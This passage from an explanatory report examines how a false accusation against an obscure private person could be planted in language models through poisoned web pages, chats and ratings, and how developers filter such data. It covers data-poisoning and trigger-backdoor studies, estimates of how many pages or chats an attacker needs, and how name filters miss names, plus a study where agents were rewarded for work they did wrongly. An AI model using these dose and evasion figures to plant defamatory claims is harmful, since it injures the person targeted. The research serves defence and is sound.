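| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points | 2.7 points |

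After pretraining, the effect depended much more on the number of planted tokens than on their share of the training data. At about 270,000 tokens the rise was around 10 points, and at about 2.7 million it was around 18, although the larger model trained on 11 times as much other text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern, and this result extends it to preferences that need no trigger. Because model size and training data grew together here, the result may partly reflect larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples.

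The pattern does not hold after fine-tuning. At the same dose, the larger model kept much less of the effect. Among the five sizes at the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the rise, the next two kept 28% and 25%, and the two largest kept 4% and 14%.

Extra poison also gained the attacker very little in the largest model. At a dose of 0.001%, a hundredth of the highest, the rise was 11.2 points after pretraining and 2.3 after fine-tuning, compared with 2.6 after fine-tuning at the highest dose. Each pair of companies had only 20 test questions, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

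The format of the text also mattered. The main experiments used passages formatted as chats between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. When the researchers removed the user and assistant labels, the largest model's preference still rose by 18.2 points in pretraining, but after fine-tuning it was 0.3 points below the clean model's. An accusation on an ordinary web page would probably look more like this unlabelled text than like a chat.

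These results seem to conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that planted beliefs persisted in models with up to 7 billion weights and saw no clear trend with size. Both studies used 0.1% poison in chat form and compared the probabilities of prewritten answers. But they used different fine-tuning data, so whether planted beliefs survive may depend heavily on how a developer tunes its models. Neither study gives much basis for predicting what would remain in a commercial model, which trains on far more text and goes through much longer tuning.

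Studies that poison fine-tuning data often find that larger models are easier to attack. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that, among 23 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, larger ones picked up harmful behaviour faster. Yan and colleagues found that the share of negative answers about Biden was 33% in a model with 7 billion weights and 40.5% in one with 65 billion. Wan and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to the attack on judgements of tone, but that the largest was less vulnerable to the attack that produced broken output.

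Most of these findings could be explained if larger models learn faster from whatever they train on. They would learn faster from poison in the fine-tuning data, but also from clean fine-tuning that follows poisoned pretraining. A larger model would then help an attacker only if the poisoned text came last in training. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly.

### Planting a single fact on purpose

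Some safety researchers teach models false facts. For example, they may want a model to believe that nobody is testing it, so that they can see how it behaves. They usually generate thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the false fact as true, then fine-tune the model on them. This work provides the most direct figures on how many examples it takes to plant one specific belief.

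According to *Believe It or Not* (2025), a false fact typically began to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each (1 million to 5 million tokens in total). Less plausible facts needed more documents. If the fact was plausible, repeating a small set of documents worked about as well as using many different ones. But for one implausible fact, using 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000, with the same total amount of training, reduced a measure of belief from 80% to 50%.

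Researchers were still using doses of this size in late 2026. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned 25 copies of an 8-billion-weight model, each on 10,000 documents about a different false fact. Many copies applied the false fact in tasks that never mentioned it directly, and stuck to it when a user objected. They also became worse at telling real people and places from invented ones.

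Fewer than 10,000 documents could be enough to cause harm. These researchers want a belief that holds up under questioning, whereas Varnham's enemy could do serious damage with a chatbot that repeats his accusation one time in ten. But their method also makes learning unusually easy, because the model sees the documents together, after its other training has finished, and no later tuning weakens the result.

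Short, blunt statements can work in smaller numbers. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. With 1,000 statements per country, the models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of direct tests. With 500, two small models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. The models must already have read the true capitals many times, so an obscure subject might need fewer statements. But the tests measured only which of two named cities the model preferred, not what it would write unprompted.

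### The studies compared

The table gives one main result from each study. "Not tested" means that the researchers did not tune the poisoned model further.

| Study | Stage | Dose | Poisoning rate | Effect | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 100 examples | About 2% | Misjudged 92.8% of hostile texts naming James Bond | Not tested |
| Yan and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 52 examples | 0.1% | 40% of answers about Joe Biden negative, up from 0% | Not tested |
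| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | About 1 million tokens per claim | 0.1% for 100 claims together | Favoured planted products and false comparisons | Persisted through fine-tuning and preference tuning |
| Alber and colleagues | Pretraining | 2,000 articles, about 1 million tokens | 0.001% | More harmful medical errors | Not part of the main result |
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens | 0.00016% to 0.0035% | Gibberish after a trigger | Not tested |
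| *Believe It or Not* | Fine-tuning | 2,000 to 10,000 documents | Nearly all of the fine-tuning data | Began to treat a false fact as true | Not tested |
| Graf and colleagues, largest model | Pretraining | About 52 million tokens | 0.1% | Preference for one company up 19.0 points | 2.6 points left |

The attacks that used the fewest examples all targeted fine-tuning, where each example has more influence because the training set is small. An outsider who publishes web pages reaches pretraining instead. Souly and colleagues used the fewest examples in pretraining, but their attack taught the model to respond to a trigger rather than to believe a claim.

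### What Varnham's enemy would need

Suppose a training set contains 50 pages falsely accusing Varnham of stealing from a children's hospice and three accurate pages that mention her. The false pages would make up 94% of the pages about her. An attacker would need about 1.7 million false pages to reach the same share for a politician who appears on 100,000 accurate ones.

That comparison extrapolates from fine-tuning examples about a president's image to web pages about a piano tuner's supposed crime. It also holds only if the model learns something from 50 pages, though 100 documents weren't enough to teach gibberish.

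The dose Varnham should worry about is roughly 420,000 to 5 million tokens. The lower figure is the amount used in the successful gibberish experiment, and the higher one is the top of the range in *Believe It or Not*. At 500 tokens per page, that would be 840 to 10,000 of her enemy's pages in the training set. Both figures come from experiments, but applying them to Varnham is again extrapolation. The true figure could be lower, because the model has learned almost nothing about her that could contradict the accusation. It could also be higher, because the 5 million tokens were added to a finished model in one go rather than spread through pretraining.

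The same uncertainty affects the estimate of 6,300 comments. If the amount of text matters rather than the number of documents, he would need about 8,400 comments in the training set to reach 420,000 tokens, which would mean posting around 210,000 at the 4% inclusion rate. Much of the text in the gibberish experiment was filler, so these figures probably overstate what he would need. Still, 250 short comments amount to only about half the smallest dose that Graf and colleagues tested, and that dose raised their smallest model's preference by only 3 points.

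It is even harder to say how much of the accusation would survive later training. The largest model in the study by Graf and colleagues kept about 14% of its planted preference, but a preference between two car makers is weak evidence of how well a false criminal record would persist. General fine-tuning is unlikely to include anything about Varnham that directly contradicts the accusation. It may instead teach the model not to discuss private people, which would hide the accusation without necessarily removing it. None of the studies in the table planted an accusation against an unknown person and then put the model through a chatbot's full training.

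## When a model learns and keeps a claim about a person

Even if hundreds of pages falsely accusing Odile Varnham of stealing from a children's hospice reach a training set, a model trained on them may not repeat the accusation when asked about her. It can learn to complete a sentence from one of those pages and still be unable to answer when someone asks who she is. It can also lose the claim as training continues, or keep the gist but get the details wrong. Researchers mostly study these effects with invented people because they can control all the training text about each person.

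### Reciting a page and answering a question

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. In the basic version, each person had a single six-sentence biography, with the facts always in the same order. They trained small models on these biographies alone, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half the people, and then tested the models with questions about the other half.

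Given the text of a biography so far, the models correctly predicted the start of the next fact more than 99% of the time, but they answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Larger models trained on each biography 1,350 times also failed. The models did best on birth dates, which always came right after the name.

Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies with different wording and shuffled sentences, but only to 41% when the wording varied and the sentences were not shuffled.

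To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read facts from a model's internal activity partway through a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, the classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where it became almost perfect. The model had tied the employer to all the text before it rather than to the person. When the model had been trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifier could read nearly all the facts before any of them appeared in the text.

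So if Varnham's enemy pastes the same paragraph onto hundreds of pages, a model might learn to recite it without connecting the theft to her name. But that isn't reliable protection. When the researchers added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, accuracy for people who still had only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. The added text had to be similar in kind, as general text from books and Wikipedia didn't help. Commercial models are trained on text about a great many people in all sorts of wording, so they may need less variety to learn about a new person.

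Developers who rewrite web pages before training may supply the varied wording themselves. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend such rewriting for important facts that appear rarely, but a program that can't distinguish these facts from lies would also produce varied versions of a false accusation.

### How often a fact has to appear

A later paper in the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024), measured repetition in exposures. An exposure is one statement of a fact during training, in any wording. Models could store about two bits of information per weight with 1,000 exposures per fact, and about one bit with 100.

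When worthless text outnumbered useful text by seven to one in the training data, the models' capacity for facts that appeared 100 times fell 20-fold, compared with only 1.3-fold for facts that appeared 1,000 times.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that learning can start quite suddenly as the share of relevant text in the training data rises. They mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text. A model with 70 million weights learned almost nothing about the 320,000 people described when their biographies made up 25% of the text, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. At 20%, it still knew almost nothing after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

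They explain this by comparing a model to someone packing a bag of limited size. Training fills the model's limited capacity with whatever most reduces prediction errors across all the text. Storing a fact about someone who rarely comes up prevents few errors, so that capacity is used for something else. Training for longer on the same mixture doesn't change which facts are worth storing.

The paper's figures imply that this small model began to learn when each person came up about once in every 110 million tokens. A model with 410 million weights, trained on more people, began at between once in 320 million and once in 430 million. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, the larger model's threshold would be roughly 23,000 to 31,000 mentions of Varnham. Commercial models are far larger still, and Gu and colleagues found that the threshold falls as models grow, so a commercial model would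 probably need far fewer mentions.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the gibberish experiment by Souly and colleagues, in which the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. One possible reason is that Gu and colleagues' small models had to store information about hundreds of thousands of people, while the gibberish attack had to teach only one response. Varnham's accuser also has only one claim to teach, so the gibberish experiment looks like the closer comparison, but no experiment described here shows whether it is.

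Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found in *How do language models learn facts?* that a model first learns what kinds of facts to expect, such as which employers are common. Its performance then stalls, sometimes for a long time, before it learns who works where. During the stall, it develops the internal mechanism for looking up facts by name. When the researchers gave a new model attention patterns from one already past this stage, the stall disappeared. A large model partway through pretraining is presumably past this stage too, so it might learn about Varnham faster than the study's small models learned about their first invented people.

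In the same experiments, as soon as the models learned facts about individuals, they also became overconfident about people who were not in their training data. A confident false answer about Varnham is therefore weak evidence that anyone planted the claim.

### Stored facts that a model can't recall

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that models answered a question correctly more often when more documents in their training data mentioned both its subject and its answer. The researchers found evidence that this relationship was causal, and it held for models with up to 176 billion weights. They estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little supporting text.

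More recent work suggests that large models store many rare facts but have trouble retrieving them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested storage by giving a model the original passage up to the point where the fact appeared, and recall by asking four questions about the fact without the passage.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but couldn't reliably recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Leading models were only a few percentage points less likely to store obscure facts than popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. When models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly.

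A chatbot could therefore recall nothing about Varnham when it answers quickly but produce the accusation after thinking for longer. The figures for storage don't apply to her, though, because even an obscure Wikipedia subject has an article that developers are likely to include in training, whereas she appears on three minor pages.

A model may also recall a fact in only one direction. It may answer that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail to name the band when asked who played its first gig there. Researchers call this the reversal curse. Calderon and colleagues found that models struggled to answer reversed questions, but did no worse on them than on forward questions when the test was multiple-choice.

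A model trained on the sentence "Odile Varnham stole from a children's hospice" learns to go from her name to the theft, while one trained on "The thief at the children's hospice was Odile Varnham" learns to go from the theft to her name. The first sentence is more dangerous because a head teacher considering hiring her will start with her name. It is also the more natural way to write an accusation. A model trained on it may not give her name when asked who robbed the hospice. A leading question such as "Was Odile Varnham the thief?" is closer to a multiple-choice test and could bring out the claim whichever sentence the model was trained on.

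### Fading between exposures

Tian and Rizoiu cite a 2024 study by Chang and colleagues as finding that a model's recall of facts added to its training text fades as pretraining continues. If so, whether a model keeps an accusation depends on how far apart the repetitions come during training, as well as on how many there are.

Suppose each page about the theft strengthens the link to Varnham's name by an amount *a*, and a fraction ρ of the link's strength survives until the next such page. After many pages, the strength just after an exposure levels off at

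a + aρ + aρ² + … = a / (1 − ρ)

If 90% of the link survives each gap between pages, it can grow to at most ten times the effect of a single page, however many pages there are. If 50% survives, the maximum is twice the effect of one page. If the developer doubles the amount of other text without adding accusations, the gaps double, so a survival rate of 90% drops to 81% and the maximum falls from ten times to about 5.3 times.

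This model is deliberately simple, and real forgetting may not follow it. Zucchet and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on new people quickly corrupted what it had stored about earlier ones. In the gibberish experiment, however, doubling the clean text barely weakened the attack. How fast a claim fades probably depends on whether later text disturbs the weights that store it. Text about other people might disturb them even if it never mentions Varnham.

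### How firmly a trained falsehood can hold

*Believe It or Not* also measured how a model behaves once it has learned a falsehood well. In the main experiments, safety researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 40,000 synthetic documents about one false fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They did this separately for each of 24 false facts in four classes of plausibility.

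| Class | Example (all are false) | What the model had already learned |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Earlier recent event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Text that contradicts it, though the claim is conceivable |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | General knowledge that contradicts it on inspection |
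| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science that plainly contradicts it |

The researchers tested whether the models would apply a false fact without a reminder. They asked one model, which had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F, to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The models generally applied their false facts in such tasks, though less reliably when the facts were egregiously wrong. The falsehoods also appeared in answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the training documents were in English.

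Most of the falsehoods also persisted when the researchers challenged the models. In one test, they told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the false fact for four turns. The models tended to abandon only the egregious errors. Giving a reasoning model more time to think made almost no difference, and the model rarely changed its position partway through its reasoning.

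The last test used probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to distinguish true statements from false ones by a model's internal activity. Ordinary probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true. The researchers then trained stricter probes to pick out implanted falsehoods in a smaller model. These probes caught most of the falsehoods, but missed every claim about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. An accusation against Varnham would be most like the claims about later events, because nothing in the model's training data contradicts it.

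Models trained on 10,000 documents instead of 40,000 still gave the false answer to most direct questions about subtle errors and earlier events. For direct questions, paraphrases of one account worked about as well as varied documents. Variety mattered more when the model had to apply the false claim elsewhere. A stranger who asks about Varnham is asking a direct question, so paraphrases might be enough to harm Varnham.

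The researchers also tried training on invented chats in which the assistant repeated the false fact. Training on both sides of the chat worked as well as training on documents, but masking the user's words weakened the effect. These results support the idea that masking gives Varnham some, but not complete, protection from accusations in conversation logs.

A model tends to abandon a falsehood more readily if it read it while answering than if it learned it in training. Sutradhar and Roger trained an 8-billion-weight model to accept whatever facts appeared in a marked part of its prompt. Under pressure, it still abandoned those facts more often than models that had learned the same kind of falsehood from documents. For events after its training data ended, it was also more likely to attribute the claim to the prompt. The same may be true of live search, so a user may find it easier to argue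 a chatbot out of an accusation it has just looked up than one it learned in training.

### What decides between conflicting claims

A training set may contain both the accusation and pages that contradict it. Earlier research cited in *Believe It or Not* suggests that models tend to favour the claim that appears more often or comes from sources that look more trustworthy.

The researchers tested the second idea by rewriting their documents. Attributing the false fact to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to none at all made no clear difference. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Stating the claim directly and keeping the documents consistent with one another helped most, while making them look realistic mattered much less.

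Allen-Zhu and Li found a stronger effect when they put the same marker at the start of every useful passage, much as a domain name might appear at the top of every Wikipedia page. With 100 exposures per fact, the marker reduced the loss of capacity caused by worthless text from 20-fold to twofold. The models learned which text was worth storing without any explanation of the marker.

The two results are compatible. A marker that identifies useful text throughout training gives the model many chances to learn its value, while an impressive name in a fine-tuning document does not. But the worthless text in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment didn't contradict the useful text, so the experiment shows what a model stores but not which of two conflicting claims it repeats. A new website set up to attack Varnham would have no track record for a model to learn from.

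Plausibility had a clearer effect. On most tests in *Believe It or Not*, the probability that a model assigned to a false answer before fine-tuning explained about 60% of the variation in how well the model learned the falsehood. The model's own plausibility ratings predicted success less well. A theft by a piano tuner doesn't conflict with basic knowledge, so this effect would give Varnham little protection.

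### Why a little-known person is more exposed

A simple formula shows how these factors might combine. Imagine that a model predicts what follows a person's name by counting pages, and that its general expectations about people carry the weight of *k* extra pages. If *F* pages make the accusation, *T* honest pages say other things about the person, and π is the chance the model would give such an accusation about a complete stranger, then

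P(accusation after the name) = (F + kπ) / (F + T + k)

Suppose *k* is 20, π is one in a thousand and there are 50 false pages. The probability of the false claim is then about 69% for Varnham, who has three honest pages, and 0.05% for a politician with 100,000. To reach 50%, an attacker would need about *T* + *k* false pages, which is 23 for Varnham and 100,020 for the politician.

That comparison exaggerates her disadvantage, because models don't learn from every page in their training data. If a model needs at least *L* pages to learn anything, the attacker needs *L* or *T* + *k* pages, whichever is larger. If *L* is 840, the low end of the earlier estimate for Varnham, an attacker needs about 120 times as many false pages to target the politician as to target her, not 4,300 times as many.

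Two other things narrow the gap further. Models are worse at recalling facts about obscure subjects, so a model could store a claim about Varnham in its weights and rarely repeat it. The politician's advantage also depends on the question, and is greatest when the question is open. All 100,000 honest pages are relevant to "Who is this politician?", but few may address "Has this politician ever been convicted of theft?"

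Researchers have tested parts of this argument but not the whole. Yan and colleagues showed that ordinary examples about Joe Biden weakened the effect of slanted ones, which supports the idea that competing text matters. The result for events after a model's training data ended fits the idea that a model learns a falsehood more easily when nothing contradicts it. However, the original model already treated many of those claims as plausible, so they were an easy test. None of the studies discussed here planted the same accusation against a famous person and an unknown one and compared the results.

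### The story can outlast its details

A model can do harm even if it reproduces an accusation inaccurately. In the bushfire study by Tian and Rizoiu, 15 of the 36 answers from models trained on the false posts asserted that people had been arrested for arson, but only seven of those 15 gave the figure of 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133.

The number of false answers varied a good deal between three training runs on the same posts, at 5, 2 and 8 out of 12 per run. The claim appeared most often in response to requests for a public briefing, in seven of nine answers.

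The researchers wrote new passages that varied the number of people charged and the legal wording separately, to find out which part of the posts led the model to learn the falsehood. The true number was 24.

| Wording in training | Number in training | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges over alleged deliberate fires | 24 | 0% | 0% |
| Charges over alleged deliberate fires | 183 | 0% | 41.7% |
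| Arrests for arson | 24 | 58.3% | 0% |
| Arrests for arson | 183 | 66.7% | 41.7% |

Each row covers only 12 answers, but the pattern is clear. The models learned about arrests from the wording, and the number had little effect on this, whether or not it was right.

The number also faded first. Asked how many people police had charged, the models trained on the original posts gave 183 in 22 of 48 replies early in training and in only 3 of 48 later. But the replies didn't become more accurate. The researchers checked each reply against thresholds of 50 and 100, both well above the true figure of 24, and wrong results rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Errors also rose after neutral training, from 55 to 68, so the posts can't account for all of them.

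This small experiment used one news story and a small Qwen model. The paper's main text and appendix give different versions of the model. The experiment suggests that a model could lose the year and the hospice from the story about Varnham but still generate the claim that a court convicted her of theft. Someone checking chatbot answers for the word "hospice" would miss that claim.

### Pages that repeat the accusation to deny it

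If a local newspaper defends Varnham, it will probably repeat the accusation to deny it. *Believe It or Not* tested something similar by putting warnings at the top of its synthetic documents. One warning stated that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version also listed which details were false. Both warnings weakened the model's belief in the egregious errors but had little or no effect on its belief in the more plausible claims. The model easily identified such documents as false when asked directly whether they were trustworthy.

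Only one approach completely prevented the false beliefs. The researchers trained the model on chats that began with an instruction to pretend the false facts were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer repeated the false facts. A newspaper can't add such an instruction to a developer's training process.

The result is worrying for Varnham because the accusation against her is plausible, and warnings helped least with plausible claims. But the experiment used 40,000 documents that asserted the falsehood at length after the warning, whereas a newspaper article would spend its space explaining why the accusation is untrue. The result therefore doesn't show that every denial spreads the claim.

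The bushfire study offers some support for corrections that focus on what is true. Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on versions of the posts that gave the accurate legal account, and only 3 of 36 answers from those models asserted arson arrests. The newspaper could put the true statement next to her name, for instance "Odile Varnham has no criminal convictions", and leave the invented details of the theft out of the headline and most of the article. Leaving out any mention of convictions would be less useful, because a model would have no accurate statement to draw on when someone asks whether she has any.

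## Filtering chats and ratings before training

Suppose an enemy of Odile Varnham tells a chatbot that a court convicted her of stealing from a children's hospice, then gives a thumbs-up to the letter it writes for him. Before training on any of this, the developer can discard the chat, ignore the rating or remove her name. Removing her name is the most promising option for Varnham, because filters that try to judge whether a user is honest or a claim is true have little evidence to use when almost nobody has heard of the person.

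### Tay and the trolls

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to learn from the people who talked to it. Within a day it was posting racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline, blaming a coordinated attack by some users. Some of Tay's worst messages came from a feature that let people make it repeat their words, which involves no learning. The episode is therefore better evidence of what happens without filters than of how a false fact enters a model's weights.

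Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta studied how to filter out such users in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022). They mixed helpful users with trolls and compared judging each message separately with judging a user's whole record. Judging the whole record generally worked better, because trolls tend to misbehave repeatedly. But the study concerned toxic language, which is easier to recognise than an invented criminal conviction. Varnham's enemy may otherwise ask for recipes and rate the answers fairly, in which case a system that scores users by their record would count him as helpful.

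### Account checks and limits per user

An account check can use an account's age, its network address and the pace of its messages. It might stop a program that opens a thousand accounts to accuse Varnham, but not one man typing on his own account. Strict checks also exclude honest people who share a network address or use privacy software.

Limiting how many examples each user can contribute makes it harder to repeat a false claim many times. With a limit of five, an attacker needs at least 50 accounts to get 250 accusations into the training data. A general limit can still fail to protect someone who is rarely discussed, since one user's five chats might be the only ones about Varnham. A limit of one example per user about any named person would be stricter, but it would also discard useful material from honest users, such as a biographer who spends months on one subject.

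These limits require a way to tell users apart. WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, has no accounts, so *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) describes grouping its chats by a scrambled network address and two browser details. Someone who switches from home internet to a phone can look like a new user. Companies with user accounts have better information, but privacy measures may remove it. OpenAI (2025) says it separates ChatGPT conversations from user accounts before training on them. To check a user's record, a developer has to do so before that step or keep an anonymous label that links each person's chats.

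### Removing duplicates

Removing duplicates would reduce a hundred identical accusations to one. OpenAI lists this among the steps it takes with pretraining data, partly to make its models less likely to learn about private individuals. A cleaned version of WildChat also keeps only the first of any identical chats.

Exact matching misses paraphrased duplicates, and looser matching catches only some of them. Allen-Zhu and Li found that facts were much more usable when models learned them from five differently worded biographies of a person rather than one. Removing duplicates therefore deletes the copies that contribute least to what a model learns and may leave the reworded versions that contribute most. It also reduces honest users' influence. If 500 people report the same error in the same words, a developer that keeps one report loses the evidence that the error is common.

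### Removing names

If a chat accuses Odile Varnham of stealing from a hospice, a filter can replace her name throughout with a label such as "private person". A model trained on the filtered chat can still learn from it that somebody stole from a hospice, but not that Varnham did. The harm comes from linking her name to the theft, so removing the name could prevent that harm without anyone having to decide whether the accusation is true.

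OpenAI says it uses a custom tool to mask personal information in training data. When it announced a public version, Privacy Filter, it said it uses a fine-tuned version in its own privacy work. It gave no error rate for ChatGPT logs in either statement. OpenAI also says it filters identifying information out of chats so that the data isn't linked to individuals, but this could mean only the user's own details. If so, the filtering would not cover Varnham, who is the subject of the chat and not its author.

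Published tests give some idea of how well name removal works, though none measures a developer's private filter on that developer's own logs. De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the public version on artificial sentences. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, used real but unusual names, each one letter away from a word for something like a place or a mineral. They also ran simulated chats containing these names through part of Clio, the system Anthropic uses to summarise how people use Claude. *Redact or Keep?* (2026) covers real tutoring conversations, in which "Newton" might be a pupil or the physicist. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested filters on police reports, which resemble the accusation in content but are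 much longer than most chats.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Privacy Filter on artificial sentences (de Bourcy and colleagues) | Found 88.5% of private people's names with no clue nearby, 99.4% with a clue just before |
| GPT-5 on short ambiguous passages (Pham and colleagues) | Found 72% of unusual names, 97% of common ones |
| Clio's summaries of simulated chats (Pham and colleagues) | Left in 3.9% of unusual names; 18.2% when the user had asked to keep the name unchanged |
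| Two-stage filter on ambiguous names from one tutoring platform (*Redact or Keep?*) | Found 89% of the names it should remove; 90% of its removals were correct |
| Privacy Filter on police reports (Walia and colleagues) | Missed at least one name in 66.6% of reports |
| Presidio, a widely used Microsoft tool, on police reports (Walia and colleagues) | Missed at least one name in 71.3% of reports |

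The police figures look far worse mainly because one missed name in a report counts as a failure. If a filter catches 98% of mentions and its mistakes are independent, it will miss at least one in about 64% of reports with 50 mentions. Privacy Filter also covers only private people, while California's rules for these reports require every person's name to be removed. A system that Walia and colleagues built on GPT-4.1 did better, missing a name or another item the state wanted removed in only 3.3% of reports.

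Other evidence from real conversations also shows automatic tools missing personal information, but it gives no rates. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) reports that Presidio missed 159 names in a set of tutoring transcripts. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that WildChat's creators removed personal details automatically, but researchers later found sensitive data still in the dataset, and the creators then took steps to remove it.

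The fewer names a filter misses, the more chats an attacker needs. Suppose Varnham's enemy wants 250 chats that still contain her name after filtering, and each chat mentions her once. He would need about 42,000 chats if the filter catches 99.4% of names, and about 2,200 if it catches 88.5%. Either would be a lot of work for one person, so even an imperfect filter helps.

Those figures hold only if the filter misses names at random, and it may not. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that Privacy Filter can miss uncommon names, and a filter that misses "Varnham" once may keep missing it. Her surname is also one letter away from Farnham, an English town. For names that resemble places, leakage in Clio's summaries rose from 7% to 30% when the user's message included a request to keep the name unchanged. However, Pham and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous sentences, and a full name followed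 by a criminal conviction is much clearer. Clio also produces usage statistics rather than training data.

Removing names has drawbacks for honest users. In *Redact or Keep?*, only 41% of the first-stage filter's removals of ambiguous names were correct before a second, larger model reviewed them. A developer that trained on the first stage's output would lose many lessons about historical figures. Name removal would also delete a friend's truthful statement that Varnham has no convictions, so the model could no longer learn anything about her from chats, good or bad.

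### Public figures and people described without a name

Privacy Filter deliberately leaves public figures' names in place, since a chatbot with no information about presidents or scientists would be much less useful. A false claim about a national politician would therefore pass this filter, but the model would also be trained on all the honest text about that politician, which might counteract the claim. Less prominent public figures, such as local councillors, may be worse off, because the filter could keep their names even when the training data contains almost nothing else about them.

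A chat can also identify Varnham without naming her, by mentioning the woman who tunes pianos in a particular town and plays in the county chess league. Privacy Filter often keeps details that aren't closely tied to a person's identity. It is also less reliable when a chat introduces an alias and uses it much later.

Such details can be enough to identify someone. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) matched pseudonymous writing to its authors. They found up to 68% of the possible matches (recall), and 90% of the matches they made were correct (precision). *AgentDoxx* (2026) describes earlier work by Li, who identified 6 of 24 people from interviews about their research projects. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that, after names were removed from chats, AI agents could still identify specific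 people by checking the remaining clues against public sources.

These studies concern privacy. Planting a claim about someone is harder than identifying them, because an agent can search the web to work out who the piano tuner is, while a model trained on the masked chat has to connect the description to her name by itself. Someone who asks "Who is Odile Varnham?" may therefore never see the accusation, but someone who asks whether the town's piano tuner is trustworthy might see it and would know whom it meant.

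### Odd prompts

The ratings attack that Hillel and colleagues tested leaves a visible sign, because the attacker's request contains the sentence that the model writes. A developer could look for answers that mostly repeat the user's words, or for requests to choose at random between two statements. It could also calculate how likely the model would be to give the same answer to a plain question about Varnham. If the answer is likely only because the user supplied it, the thumbs-up is weak evidence of what the model should tell anyone else.

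Blocking one known wording won't be enough. In open-ended tests, using several versions of the request worked about 2.5 percentage points better than using one. A broad filter would discard ratings from people who ask a chatbot to proofread a paragraph, translate a letter or play a game. It would also miss an attacker who asks for help with an ordinary letter and approves the result.

### Agreement among raters

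A developer can require several people to rate the same answer. This is easy with paid raters but awkward with live chats, where usually only one person sees each answer. Few other users will ever ask about Varnham, so to get more ratings the developer would have to show the accusation to people who know nothing about her.

Their agreement helps only if they are more often right than wrong. If each of three independent raters approves a false answer with probability *w*, the chance that most of them approve it is

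3*w*²(1 − *w*) + *w*³

When *w* is 30%, a majority vote of three raters lowers the error rate to about 22%. When *w* is 70%, perhaps because the answer is fluent and the raters can't check it, the vote raises the error rate to about 78%. A rater who knows that the story is false would be outvoted by two who don't know and like how it is written.

In one experiment in *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), small models acted as customer-service agents and trained each night on conversations that had seemed to satisfy the customer. Another AI system played the customers, who could see what the agent told them but not whether it had made the right change in the company's database. They often thanked the agent for work it had done wrongly, so 80% of the conversations chosen for training were failures. The program that judged the customers' reactions had mostly read them correctly, but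 the customers didn't know the work was wrong.

The larger of the two models went from completing 23% of its test tasks to 4%. This drop is weak evidence about the effect of bad lessons, because the model also fell to 13% when it trained only on real successes, and each condition had only three runs. The 80% figure is more useful here, though it also comes from simulated customers and small models.

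People who rate an answer about Varnham are in the same position as those customers. They can judge whether a letter is polite, but they can't see court records in the chat window. Even an honest thumbs-up may reward a false accusation, so checking that raters are sincere won't fix this. Kongsilp recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result. For Varnham, the developer would use such ratings to teach tone but not as evidence of fact. The developer would then also ignore what the few raters who do know her say about the facts.

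### A second model's verdict

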